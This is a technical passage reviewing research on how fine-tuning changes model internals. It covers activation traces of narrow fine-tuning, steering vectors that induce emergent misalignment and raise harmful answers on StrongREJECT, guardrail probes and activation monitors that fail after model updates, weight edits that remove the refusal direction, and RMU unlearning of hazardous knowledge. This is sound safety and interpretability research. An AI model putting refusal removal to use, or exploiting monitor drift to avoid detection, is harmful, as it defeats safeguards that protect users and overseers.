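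The researchers measured the change in the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the actual next token. As a baseline, they repeated the replacement with 64 other directions, each the difference between the original model's activations at two random positions in chat data. They avoided completely random directions because later layers might hardly respond to them, which would make any real effect look large by comparison.

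They tested Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B (8B in some passages of the paper) and Gemma 3 1B, averaging over three false facts. On the fine-tuning documents, the replacement increased the loss in all three models clearly more than the baseline directions did, so all three were using this direction to predict the documents. On unrelated text, the replacement reduced the loss in Qwen and Llama, as the overfitting explanation predicts.

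In Gemma, the loss on unrelated text rose slightly, but the baseline directions had a similar effect. Minder and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changed Gemma's activations so much that a value from the original model is incompatible with them, whichever direction it replaces. The resulting disruption could hide any benefit of removing the offset, so the Gemma result neither supports nor contradicts the claim that the offset harms predictions on unrelated text.

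The loss also provides little evidence about the false belief. The model could use the offset to represent the general subject of cakes, which it needs to predict thousands of documents about them, and store the claim about frozen butter elsewhere. To test this, the researcher would have to make the same replacement while asking the model about the claim.

### Mixed training data and broader fine-tuning

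If the offset comes from the uniformity of the training data, more varied data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues added ordinary web text to the 40,000 false documents. Adding 4,000 texts made the traces much weaker. With 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2, and with 80,000, steering was close to the baseline in all three models.

They also measured whether the models still believed the false facts. Their score averages three tests: a multiple-choice question, open questions, and a comparison between a context in which the false fact holds and one in which the true fact holds. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first 4,000 added texts reduced the trace to the baseline but also lowered the belief score. In Qwen and Gemma, the belief weakened much less than the trace. Training Qwen on fewer false documents reduced the trace but, as with the added texts in Llama, also reduced the belief.

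The models with emergent misalignment are clearer evidence that the trace can weaken without a similar change in behaviour. When Minder and colleagues added unrelated chat data to the harmful advice, the traces became weaker, though the agent still did better with them than with chat alone. Misaligned behaviour persisted in every case and decreased slightly in some. The misalignment depended much more on whether the advice concerned money, medicine or sport than on the added data.

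The researchers also tried to block the offset during training by removing the components along the five average differences from the middle layer at every step. This worked less well than varying the data. Substantial traces remained in all three models, and the agent's grades changed as intended for only one of them. Evidently, a model prevented from using the known directions can still develop other readable ones.

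Ordinary chat training left little or no trace in the three models the researchers compared before and after it. The only clear difference from the baseline was seven Chinese tokens at one position in Qwen3 1.7B, such as the words for "under the condition". The researchers did not have the companies' training data, so they substituted a public dataset and gave the grader only a general description of chat training. This could have hidden a weak trace, but hardly one as obvious as those left by narrow fine-tuning.

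Chat training changes a model's behaviour profoundly, even though it leaves no readable offset. The missing offset therefore suggests that the training had no single subject, not that the model learned nothing. Similarly, when a fine-tuned model's origin is unknown, a list full of words about cakes is strong evidence that it was trained on text about cakes, but an uninformative list rules out very little.

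Results for specialised but realistic training fall in between. Minder and colleagues examined three models that had been trained to answer questions about medical, food or satellite images. The activation differences showed almost no trace of this training, yet an agent that saw them and asked the models no questions described the training better than a chat-only agent with 50 prompts. When the first agent could ask five questions, it lost most of this advantage. It could not send images, so it often asked about an image it described in words, and the original and fine-tuned models gave similar answers.

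These results also suggest that methods tested on narrow model organisms may look better than they are, because an objective that dominates the activations is much easier to find than one goal among many in a broadly trained model. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training while checking that the model still learns its objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which applies the logit lens and steering to activation differences, likewise argues that a model organism's interpretability depends strongly on how it was trained. To make the steering test fairer, a language model acting as the "investigator" compares steered and unsteered answers without labels showing which is which.

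### Adding the difference to the original model

The replacement test removes part of the change from a fine-tuned model. The opposite experiment is to add the average change to the original model and see whether the new behaviour appears. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, with models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code.

The lens averages over unrelated texts, but they used the 6,000 programming requests from the fine-tuning data, without the answers. They averaged the activation difference over all the tokens of each request and then over the requests. They multiplied the resulting vector by three and added it to the original model's activations in two to four neighbouring layers while the model read a prompt and generated the next three tokens.

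The table shows results on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. Each figure is the percentage of answers that a language model judged both harmful and coherent.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
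| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

In every model, steering with the vector produced a higher rate of harmful answers than the fine-tuning it came from. Vectors from models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice also raised the rate in Qwen3.5-27B. The steered models' answers contained less out-of-place programming content than the fine-tuned models' answers, so the vector seems to transfer harmfulness better than subject matter.

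Cao and colleagues conclude that steering causes more severe misalignment than fine-tuning, but the two interventions differ in size. They scale the steering vector to three times its natural length and add it at several layers. Since the residual stream carries each addition forward, adding four similar vectors could displace the activations about twelve times as much as fine-tuning did. The fine-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama gave fewer harmful answers on this test than the originals, so steering these models did not reproduce an effect of their fine-tuning.

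A separate test with Qwen3.5-27B varied the strength of vectors in layers 0 to 15. At the natural strength of 1, one of the 313 answers was harmful and coherent, compared with 19.8% for the fine-tuned model. The rate rose to 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at 3 and to zero at 5, where almost all the answers were nonsense. The average offset alone, at its natural size, therefore probably does not explain the fine-tuned model's behaviour. The rest may depend on changes that vary with the input, which averaging removes.

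The smaller differences in the table are also uncertain. For what appears to be the same configuration of Qwen3.5-27B, the paper reports 23.3% in the main comparison and 33.6% in a test of different layers. That difference is larger than the gap between the fine-tuned and steered models.

The test may also measure something other than emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues themselves note that emergent misalignment differs from a jailbreak, because a misaligned model may still refuse directly harmful requests while giving harmful answers to open-ended questions. StrongREJECT consists of directly harmful requests, so a high score may mainly show that the vector weakens refusals.

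As a control, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on secure code and built a vector in the same way. This vector produced no harmful answers on StrongREJECT or on a second set of 300 harmful requests, and nearly all the answers were coherent. An arbitrary fine-tuning vector is therefore not enough to cause the effect. However, the model fine-tuned on secure code gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the StrongREJECT requests and 15% of the second set. Fine-tuning had made it less safe, but the average activation difference, even at three times its natural length, did not reproduce that change in the original model.

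## Following a concept direction through further training

The average difference in activations between the original and fine-tuned networks on unrelated text can show what the fine-tuning was about, but not what it did to a concept the network already had. To study that, a researcher has to locate the concept in both networks. The concept may have kept its direction, changed direction, shifted as a whole or disappeared.

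### Matching concepts before and after fine-tuning

Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, compared concepts in LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images, before and after fine-tuning it on image descriptions. Separate runs used about 27,000 descriptions that mention places, 21,000 that mention colours and 5,000 that mention sentiments.

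The researchers start with a word such as "dog" and a set of images that the model describes using that word. They record one residual-stream pattern per image and sort the patterns into 20 clusters with K-means. The average of each cluster serves as a concept vector. To describe the concept in words, they apply the logit lens to this vector and keep the highest-scoring words.

The same images then produce a second set of centres in the fine-tuned model. Each original concept $u_i$ is paired with the new concept $u'_j$ that has the highest cosine similarity to it:

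$$m(i) = \arg\max_j\, \cos(u_i, u'_j)$$

A second measure is the percentage of the original concept's words that also appear in its match. In one pair from the run on places, the words changed from "photograph", "slice", "plate" and "hand" to "plate", "table", "piece" and "restaurant", so only "plate" remained of these four. Other concepts had no words in common with their matches.

The supplement to *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* tracks both measures during training, using a smaller captioning set-up so that longer runs take less compute. The average cosine and average word overlap with the original concepts fell throughout all three runs, the longest of which lasted about 17,000 steps. Individual concepts changed at different rates. Among the 20 concepts for "dog", two that were really about hot dogs changed relatively little.

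A cosine can fall even when a concept has not changed relative to the others, because the concept vectors are locations and the angles between them depend on the origin. Suppose A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1) are three concept centres, and fine-tuning adds (2, 0) to everything. The nearest match of the original C is then the shifted B, with a cosine of 0.95, compared with 0.89 for the shifted C. No original concept is matched to the shifted C, so it would look like a new concept, although the three are arranged exactly as before. Subtracting each model's centroid before computing the cosines avoids this error. Requiring a one-to-one matching, as Khayatan and colleagues do in their next experiment, also gives the right pairs in this example.

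### Recovering the fine-tuned concepts with shift vectors

That experiment tests whether adding a vector to an original concept produces the fine-tuned one. If image $m$ has the pattern $a_m$ in the original model and $b_m$ in the fine-tuned one, the *shift vector* of concept $k$ is the average difference over the images $A_k$ in its group:

$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m\in A_k}(b_m-a_m)$$

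The shifted concept is $u_k + \alpha\Delta_k$, usually with $\alpha = 1$. Khayatan and colleagues tested 14 words, from "dog" to "traffic light". Most shifted concepts shared more words with their fine-tuned match than the original concepts did. For five concepts in the supplement, cosine similarity with the fine-tuned match rose from 0.60–0.72 to 0.90–0.99. The number of groups made little difference, and the improvement was larger in deeper layers.

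This is weaker evidence than it seems. With K-means, $u_k$ is the average of $a_m$ over the same images, so for $\alpha = 1$

$$u_k+\Delta_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m\in A_k} b_m$$

The "recovered" concept is therefore just the fine-tuned model's average pattern for the images in the original group. It is close to a fine-tuned centre whenever the two models group the images similarly. This also explains why $\alpha = 1$ was the best or nearly the best value in all three runs. The result does not show that the original model already contained the fine-tuned concepts, because the shift vectors come from the fine-tuned model's activations.

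The agreement between the shifts of individual images is more informative. Khayatan and colleagues measured it as the average cosine between each image's shift and its group's shift vector, much as Sinii and colleagues did for tokens in a steered network. Most groups had values between about 0.6 and 0.95, so a single vector describes the change in some concepts well and in others only roughly. Images that shift in the same way are more likely to remain a group, and groups with more consistent shifts also had better recovery, with correlations of 0.58 for places, 0.65 for colours and 0.45 for sentiments.

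### Readable concepts with rotated directions

Clustering finds concepts without labels. When labels are available, a researcher can train a probe on each network and compare the results. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) did this for the sex and age of gorillas. They compared DINOv3, a general-purpose image network, with a version fine-tuned to recognise individual gorillas in camera-trap images. The fine-tuning trains the network to represent images of the same animal similarly and images of different animals differently, without using labels for sex or age.

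Primatologists had supplied those labels for the dataset's 45,232 images. At every layer, the researchers averaged the activations over all parts of the image and trained a linear probe on the result. They tested each probe on gorillas that neither it nor the fine-tuned network had seen in training, and measured its performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For sex, the AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen male image a higher score than a randomly chosen female one, so 0.5 is chance.

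In the fine-tuned network, the AUC was highest in the later layers and reached 0.91 for sex and 0.89 for age. The original network gave similar values, so fine-tuning had not created these concepts. But the directions had changed. The cosine between the two networks' probe directions for sex fell gradually from about 0.95 in the first layer to about 0.25 in the last. Two unrelated directions in a space of 768 units typically have a cosine of around 0.04, so even the last-layer directions are partly aligned.

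Nolting and colleagues then applied each network's probes to the other network without retraining the probes. They still worked well in most layers but did worse near the output. So the old probe still worked in layers where the probe directions had already diverged considerably.

This is possible because a probe responds only to the component of a pattern along its own direction. Suppose A, B and C have a third unit that is zero in all of them, and the concept is present in A and C but not in B. Fine-tuning then makes the third unit respond strongly to the concept, so the patterns become (1, 0, 3), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 3). The difference between the average pattern with the concept and the pattern without it changes from (1, −½, 0) to (1, −½, 3), a rotation of about 70 degrees. A probe that reads the first unit still makes no mistakes, because that unit has not changed. A new probe would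 probably put most of its weight on the third unit, so a researcher who compared only the two directions would wrongly expect the old probe to fail.

In a larger comparison, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found the same pattern in language models. The probes separate harmful from harmless requests in XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the harmless requests deliberately use alarming words, such as one about killing a computer process. Tsatsos trained the probes on four base models, then applied them unchanged to versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning. The difference between a model's average patterns for harmful and harmless prompts gives a direction, and the rotation in the last column is the angle between that direction before and after fine-tuning.

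| Base model | Old probe on base | Old probe on successor | New probe on successor | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

The old probes performed almost as well on the successors as on the base models. New probes did slightly better, so the successors separate the two kinds of prompt a little more clearly. Chat versions of the same base models gave similar results, with rotations of 17 to 34 degrees.

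Tsatsos also calculated how much of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts a probe should keep after a rotation. If the two sets of prompts formed equally round clouds, a probe at an angle $\theta$ to the new direction would keep a share $\cos\theta$, which here would be 82% to 86%. Converting the AUCs to separations gives 88% to 98%. So part of the rotation seems to have been like the one in the three-unit example, where the direction gains a component that the old probe does not read.

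To establish a baseline for the rotation of the harmfulness direction, Tsatsos constructed 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Most of them rotated by similar amounts, so a rotation of 30 to 35 degrees is typical of this kind of training and does not indicate a particular effect on harmfulness. On raw activations, a few units with extreme values dominated the cosine for one model, which varied between 0.63 and 0.99 depending on the prompts used. Tsatsos therefore divided each unit's activation by its standard deviation in the base model.

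### Displacement, rotation and loss

Neither the angle between two directions nor a single probe can show whether a concept has been lost, but three tests in sequence can separate the main possibilities.

1. Apply the old probe unchanged to the modified network.
2. Keep the old direction and refit only the threshold.
3. Train a new probe on the modified network.

Suppose the old probe detects the concept when the first unit exceeds ½. The next table shows the fewest mistakes possible with each test on A, B and C after each of three changes. The first change adds the offset (2, 0), the second swaps the two units, and the third sets the first unit to zero, which turns A into (0, 0) and both B and C into (0, 1).

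| Change | Old probe | Refitted threshold | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First unit set to zero | 2 | 1 | 1 |

As in the earlier examples, a probe for a displaced concept needs only a new threshold, while the swap requires a probe with a new direction. In the third case, B and C have identical patterns although only C contains the concept, so no probe can separate them. If the old probe works unchanged, the patterns may still have moved, but only in ways that it does not detect.

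The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so it cannot distinguish the first test from the second, and a displaced concept can look unchanged. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, show how large the effect can be. They trained probes to flag harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the underlying language model with a later version, making 18 comparisons across 16 pairs of public models.

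In ten of the comparisons, the share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a researcher who looked only at the AUC would have missed these changes. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase. This needs no new labels, but it guarantees only the error rate on harmless prompts, so researchers have to measure separately how many harmful prompts the probe still flags.

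The shifts were not pure offsets, so Shire and Kim predicted the new error rate from both the average and the standard deviation of the scores for harmless prompts. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of 63 further comparisons. They also cite Varshney's result on constructed scores, where a new threshold recovers most of the accuracy lost to a displacement but less than half of the accuracy lost when the signal weakens. A partial recovery in the second test can therefore mean that the concept was both displaced and weakened, or that it also rotated.

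Other updates do require a new direction. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) finds that storing a model's weights with less precision leaves old probes largely intact, but that fine-tuning with adapters often makes them unreliable. In many of these cases the concept is still present and only the old direction no longer fits. Researchers can sometimes repair the old probe without labels by running the same inputs through both models and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. But the map can restore the probe's AUC without making its old threshold usable again. When Shire and Kim fitted one by ridge regression, the error rate on harmless prompts remained too far from its target in every case they tested.

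### What a new probe can learn by itself

A weakness of the third test, but not the first two, is that a new probe may learn the task itself instead of detecting a representation that survived.

The gorilla probes, for example, separated the training images perfectly (AUC 1.00). But only 46 gorillas in the training set had a label for sex, and the probes had 768 units to work with. Since the fine-tuned network places all images of one animal close together, a probe could probably have separated the animals perfectly even if each animal's label had been assigned at random. The AUC of 0.91 on gorillas outside the training set is therefore the result that matters.

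Testing a probe on new animals does not rule out every shortcut. Nolting and colleagues also examined polar bears in zoos, some of which kept only females, so a probe could predict sex from the enclosure. They therefore held out whole zoos from training, although this left only two bears for the test. In images of female gorillas with infants, the regions that contributed most to the probe's prediction often included the infant.

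For language models, a useful control is a classifier that is given only the prompt's text. On XSTest, the best one Tsatsos tried reached an AUC of 0.73, well below the probes. On a second set of prompts from other sources, it reached 0.64, and the probe on Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.03 better. A new probe with such a small advantage may be detecting little more than alarming words, which any language model has to represent to process the prompt.

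As with the decoders trained on unlearned models, the most informative control is the same kind of probe trained on a network that never had the concept. The researcher should test all the probes on kinds of input they weren't trained on. If the new probe on the modified network does no better than the control probe, its success isn't evidence that the concept survived. If it does as well as a probe on the original network, and clearly better than the control, the information is still there. For a large language model, a network that never had the concept is often unavailable. It is easier to train the probe on arbitrary labels or train a classifier on the text alone, but these controls only measure how much the probe can memorise or read off the input.

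The old probe cannot adapt to the modified network, so its success is stronger evidence that the network still represents the concept. But the probe may have relied on a shortcut from the start, rather than on the concept itself, in which case the test shows only that the shortcut survived.

### Steering built into the weights

So far, fine-tuning has acted on concepts the network learned in training. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed a concept direction, then tested whether ordinary fine-tuning would reverse the change. They studied two behaviours in five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, suppressing the refusal of harmful requests and strengthening the tendency to give brief answers.

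To find the direction for refusal, they subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. For brevity, they compared the same questions with and without an instruction to answer briefly. Scaling the difference of means to length 1 gives the direction $d$. A pattern $h$ has the component $d^{\top}h$ along it, and subtracting this component removes the direction:

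$$h' = h - d\,(d^{\top}h)$$

The same effect can be built into the network permanently. Each layer writes to the residual stream by multiplying some intermediate activations by a matrix $W$, so it is enough to remove the direction from what the matrix can write:

$$W' = W - a\,d\,d^{\top}W$$

With $a = 1$, the matrix's output has no component along $d$. Smaller values of $a$ only weaken that component, and changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens it. Glass and colleagues removed the refusal direction completely in the three Llama models. For the refusal direction in the other two models, and for the brevity direction in all five, they chose a separate strength for each layer.

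Both edits change the distances between patterns, because they affect only inputs that have a component along $d$. If $d$ = (1, 0), full removal is the third change in the table of probe errors, and strengthening with $a = 1$ doubles the first unit. Neither edit is a constant offset, which cannot be built into a weight matrix and needs a separate bias term, like the trained vectors described earlier.

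After the edit, the researchers trained all the weights in one of two ways. The first was *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) on 262,144 examples from a general collection of instructions and answers. They estimate that about 0.1% of these, or roughly 260, are refusals. The second was *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a separate model scores the answers. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model refused. The last column is a control, in which unedited models received the same SFT.

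| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Edited, then RLHF | Only SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 | 99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 | 96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 | 98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 | 79 |

SFT brought back most of the refusals, even though few of its examples were refusals. Glass and colleagues measure recovery against the original model, and by that measure the edit lost 69% of its effect on average and all of it in SOLAR. But SFT also raised refusals in the unedited SOLAR, to 79%. After SFT, the edited SOLAR still refused 17 percentage points less often than the unedited one, so the edit kept some of its effect.

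RLHF hardly changed the refusal rate. This does not show that RLHF generally has a smaller effect, because the two kinds of training used different data, and the RLHF run had fewer than half as many steps and a tenth of the learning rate.

The brevity edit shortened answers from an average of 108 tokens to 61. The average was 69 tokens after SFT and 59 after RLHF. SFT kept the answers equally short or shortened them further in the three Llama models, but returned them to their original length in SOLAR. The researchers attribute the better average result to the training data, which contains refusals but few examples that specifically reward long answers. They did not test this explanation directly by varying the number of refusals.

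### Whether fine-tuning reversed the edit

The simplest explanation for the returning refusals would be that SFT restored the direction in the weights. Glass and colleagues tested this in several ways. They first measured how strongly the matrices write along $d$ and calculated how much of the lost strength had returned:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert d^{\top}W_{\mathrm{ft}}\rVert-\lVert d^{\top}W_{\mathrm{steer}}\rVert}{\lVert d^{\top}W_{\mathrm{orig}}\rVert-\lVert d^{\top}W_{\mathrm{steer}}\rVert}$$

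The subscripts stand for the original, edited and fine-tuned weights. A $\rho$ of 1 would mean full recovery. For refusal after SFT, $\rho$ averaged 0.010 and reached at most 0.019. Across all 20 runs, $\rho$ had no clear relationship with the recovery of the behaviour.

This measure compares only strengths, so they also compared the whole matrices. If $E$ is the change made by the edit and $U$ the change made by fine-tuning, the fraction of the edit that fine-tuning cancelled is

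$$\mathrm{rev} = -\frac{\langle U,E\rangle}{\lVert E\rVert^2}$$

where $\langle U,E\rangle$ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. This was 0.09% on average and never more than 0.79%.

Fine-tuning changed what the matrices write along $d$ about three times as much as what they write along random directions. But in the six runs where the edit had removed the direction completely, the new weights along $d$ had an average cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the original ones, so they bore little resemblance to what the edit had removed.

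These measurements show convincingly that SFT did not undo the edit in the matrices that the researchers edited and measured, but not where the refusals now come from. A layer's output along $d$ is $d^{\top}Wz$, which depends on both the weights $W$ and the intermediate activations $z$, and fine-tuning changes both. Later layers may also have learned to respond to weaker signals, or to other directions that still distinguish harmful requests. Glass and colleagues did not examine the matrices that attention uses to read the residual stream.

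The researcher could narrow this down with probes, first by projecting the activations for harmful and harmless requests onto the old $d$ in the original, edited and fine-tuned models. If $d$ again separated the two kinds of request well after SFT, the old direction would be back in use despite the edited weights. If only a newly trained probe could separate them, the model might be using a different direction, but this probe would have to separate them better than one trained on the edited model. Otherwise it might only be detecting that a request is harmful, which the edited model could probably still represent after it had stopped refusing.

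The decisive test would be to remove each direction in turn from the fine-tuned model and count the refusals. Glass and colleagues expect that removing the old $d$ again would no longer suppress refusals, but they did not run this test. They recommend checking the behaviour itself after any further training, because the edit can remain in the weights without having its intended effect.

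## Unlearning by redirecting activations

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity from language models. Unlike a steering vector, which shifts the activations of every input, RMU trains the model to move the activations of forget inputs toward one random vector and keep those of retain inputs near their original values.

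Perfect training would make the activation patterns of all forget inputs identical. If training only brings them close together, CKA and Euclidean RSA on these inputs can still give a perfect similarity score, because both ignore a uniform change of scale.

### The two-part loss

Let $h(x)$ be the pattern of input $x$ at a chosen layer of the model in training, and $h_0(x)$ the pattern at the same layer of a frozen copy of the original. RMU minimises

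$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_F}\lVert h(x_F) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_R}\lVert h(x_R)-h_0(x_R)\rVert^2$$

where $x_F$ stands for forget inputs and $x_R$ for retain inputs. The vector $u$ has length 1 and a random direction that stays the same throughout training, and the coefficient $c$ sets how far the target $cu$ lies from the origin. The first term is the average squared distance of the forget patterns from this target. The second is the average squared distance of the retain patterns from where they started, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

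*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) used $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$ for Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. The forget inputs were texts on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and the retain inputs came from Wikipedia. The loss applied to a single layer, usually layer 7, and training changed only that layer and the two before it. The loss does not refer to the model's answers, which change only because the later layers receive unfamiliar activations.

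The target direction is only partly random, because each entry of $u$ starts as a random number between 0 and 1 and is therefore positive. In a layer with thousands of units, $u$ has a cosine of about 0.87 with the uniform direction, and two independently drawn vectors have a cosine of about 0.75 with each other. Most of the language-model patterns that Gupta and colleagues measured were nearly at right angles to the uniform direction. RMU should therefore raise the mean activation across units for forget inputs, a change that framed RSA can detect but correlation distance discards.

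The first version of *The WMDP Benchmark* used a different target. Its method, CUT, subtracted the activations for a prompt about an expert in a hazardous subject from those for a prompt about a novice. The target for each forget input was its original activations plus a multiple of this difference. In Zephyr-7B, CUT lowered accuracy on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%, from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, overall accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but it dropped sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the hazardous material. Retain inputs from Wikipedia do little to specify which related knowledge the model should keep.

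### How distances among forget inputs shrink

What RMU does to the geometry in an ideal case follows from the loss. The following is a derivation, not a measurement. Suppose training moves every forget pattern the same fraction $t$ of the way from its original position $x_i$ to the target $r = cu$:

$$y_i = (1-t)\,x_i + t\,r$$

The target cancels when one pattern is subtracted from another:

$$\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2 = (1-t)^2\,\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2$$

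At $t = 0.5$, the squared distances shrink to 25% of their original values, and at $t = 0.9$ to 1%. All distances shrink by the same factor, so RSA and CKA equal 1 for every $t$ below 1. At $t = 1$, all patterns coincide and both scores are undefined.

For example, suppose the forget inputs are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1), the target is (10, 10) and $t = 0.9$. The inputs move to (9.1, 9), (9, 9.1) and (9.1, 9.1), and the squared distances AB, AC and BC fall from 2, 1 and 1 to 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The next table compares the scores for these three inputs with the scores after adding a retain input D, which stays at (0, 0).

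| Score | A, B and C | A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, Pearson | 1 | 0.01 |
| RSA, Spearman | 1 | 0.43 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.47 |

D lies at the origin, so it also shows what a reference pattern there would contribute. Two simpler measurements can detect the change without retain inputs. The first is the average squared distance among the forget inputs divided by its value in the original model, which equals $(1-t)^2$. The second is the shift in the centroid $m$, which equals $t(r-m)$. In the example, the centroid moves from (0.67, 0.67) to (9.07, 9.07).

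A probe's output before the logistic function becomes $(1-t)\,w_c^{\top}x + t\,w_c^{\top}r + b_c$. A probe that reads the concept from the first unit with a threshold of ½ now detects it in all three inputs, but a new threshold of 9.05 again separates A and C from B. Uniform shrinkage therefore preserves everything a linear probe could read, but on a smaller scale.

Real training will not move all patterns by the same fraction, and the shrinkage makes small irregularities matter more. At $t = 0.9$, a random deviation one tenth as long as a pattern's original distance from the centroid is as large as the distance that remains. For 100 inputs with a participation ratio of 20 in a layer of 4,096 units, independent deviations of this size in all directions would lower CKA to about 0.95. Deviations three times as long would lower it to about 0.6. So a low CKA on forget inputs after RMU doesn't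 necessarily mean that training rearranged their patterns systematically.

### Confidence, the coefficient and the choice of layer

Dang, Pham and colleagues explain RMU's effect on answers by assuming that the activation of every token in a forget input equals $cu$ plus a small random error. The later layers then receive almost the same vector for any forget prompt. The researchers approximate these layers as linear and show that the logits, the model's scores for possible next tokens, follow a normal distribution around the output for $cu$. They interpret this randomness as low confidence, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

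The derivation explains why answers stop depending on the question, but it explains low confidence less well, because the output for $cu$ could still give one token a high probability. The researchers also argue that a larger $c$ makes the logits more random, since it increases the variance of the target's entries. But the target is the same for all inputs, so this variance doesn't make the logits differ between inputs.

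Their measurements are more direct evidence. They had the original and RMU models answer 3,260 benchmark questions and recorded the highest logit at each of 30 generated tokens. In the RMU models, these values were lower and varied less.

Raising $c$ made accuracy on hazardous questions fall faster and further, but it also reduced accuracy on MMLU. The cosine between the forget patterns and $u$ also rose, and most values were close to 1 for $c = 5$ and $c = 10$.

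This result could come from the collapse in the derivation or from a pure offset. Adding $6.5u$ to the pattern for every forget input would leave the distances between the patterns unchanged, but a pattern of length 1 at right angles to $u$ would then have a cosine of 0.988 with $u$. The published cosines therefore cannot show how much those distances shrink. They also come from averages over each input's tokens, so they don't show whether the individual tokens have converged.

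With $c$ fixed at 6.5, RMU worked in layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr-7B but not in layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, the forget patterns started shorter than 6.5 and grew toward that length during training. In the later layers, they were already longer and their length hardly changed, so the first term of the loss did not converge. The model's output was also less sensitive to noise in later layers, which suggests that these layers need a larger $c$.

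Their solution, Adaptive RMU, replaces $c$ with a multiple of the length of each forget input's original activation, so the target becomes $\beta\lVert h_0(x_F)\rVert u$. They used $\beta = 5$. In layers 11 to 31, this lowered average accuracy by a further 15.6% in biology and 9.6% in cybersecurity. The table shows accuracy in per cent with layer 7 as the target layer.

| Zephyr-7B | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
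|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

Adaptive RMU's targets lie along a line instead of at a single point, as in RMU. If the forget patterns reached these targets exactly, they would differ only according to their original lengths. In the example, A and B have the same length and would coincide, while C would lie further out. The squared distances would change from 2, 1 and 1 to 0, 4.3 and 4.3. RSA with a Pearson comparator would then give −1, and CKA would give 0.32, so two similar unlearning methods can receive very different scores on the same forget inputs.

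### Concept directions as targets

A target can also have a meaning. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, replaced the random vector with a concept direction and found that the unlearned model acquired behaviour related to the concept. They trained a linear probe to distinguish two sets of prompts, such as true and false answers, and scaled its weights to a vector $\lambda$ of length 1. They then tested two targets for forget inputs, leaving the retain term as in RMU:

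$$h_0(x_F) + c\,\lambda \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_0(x_F) - c\,\big(\lambda^{\top}h_0(x_F)\big)\lambda$$

They call the version with the first target Representational Addition (RAd) and the version with the second Representational Ablation (RAb).

Like CUT's, RAd's target shifts every forget input's activation by the same vector, so if training reached it exactly, even the raw distances between these activations would stay the same.

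RAb removes the component along $\lambda$ when $c = 1$, but the experiment on truthfulness in Zephyr-7B used $c = 50$. With that value, the target reverses the component and makes it 49 times as large, so "ablation" is a misleading name for it. If $\lambda$ = (1, 0), A moves to (−49, 0) and C to (−49, 1), while B stays at (0, 1). RSA with a Pearson comparator then falls to 0.50.

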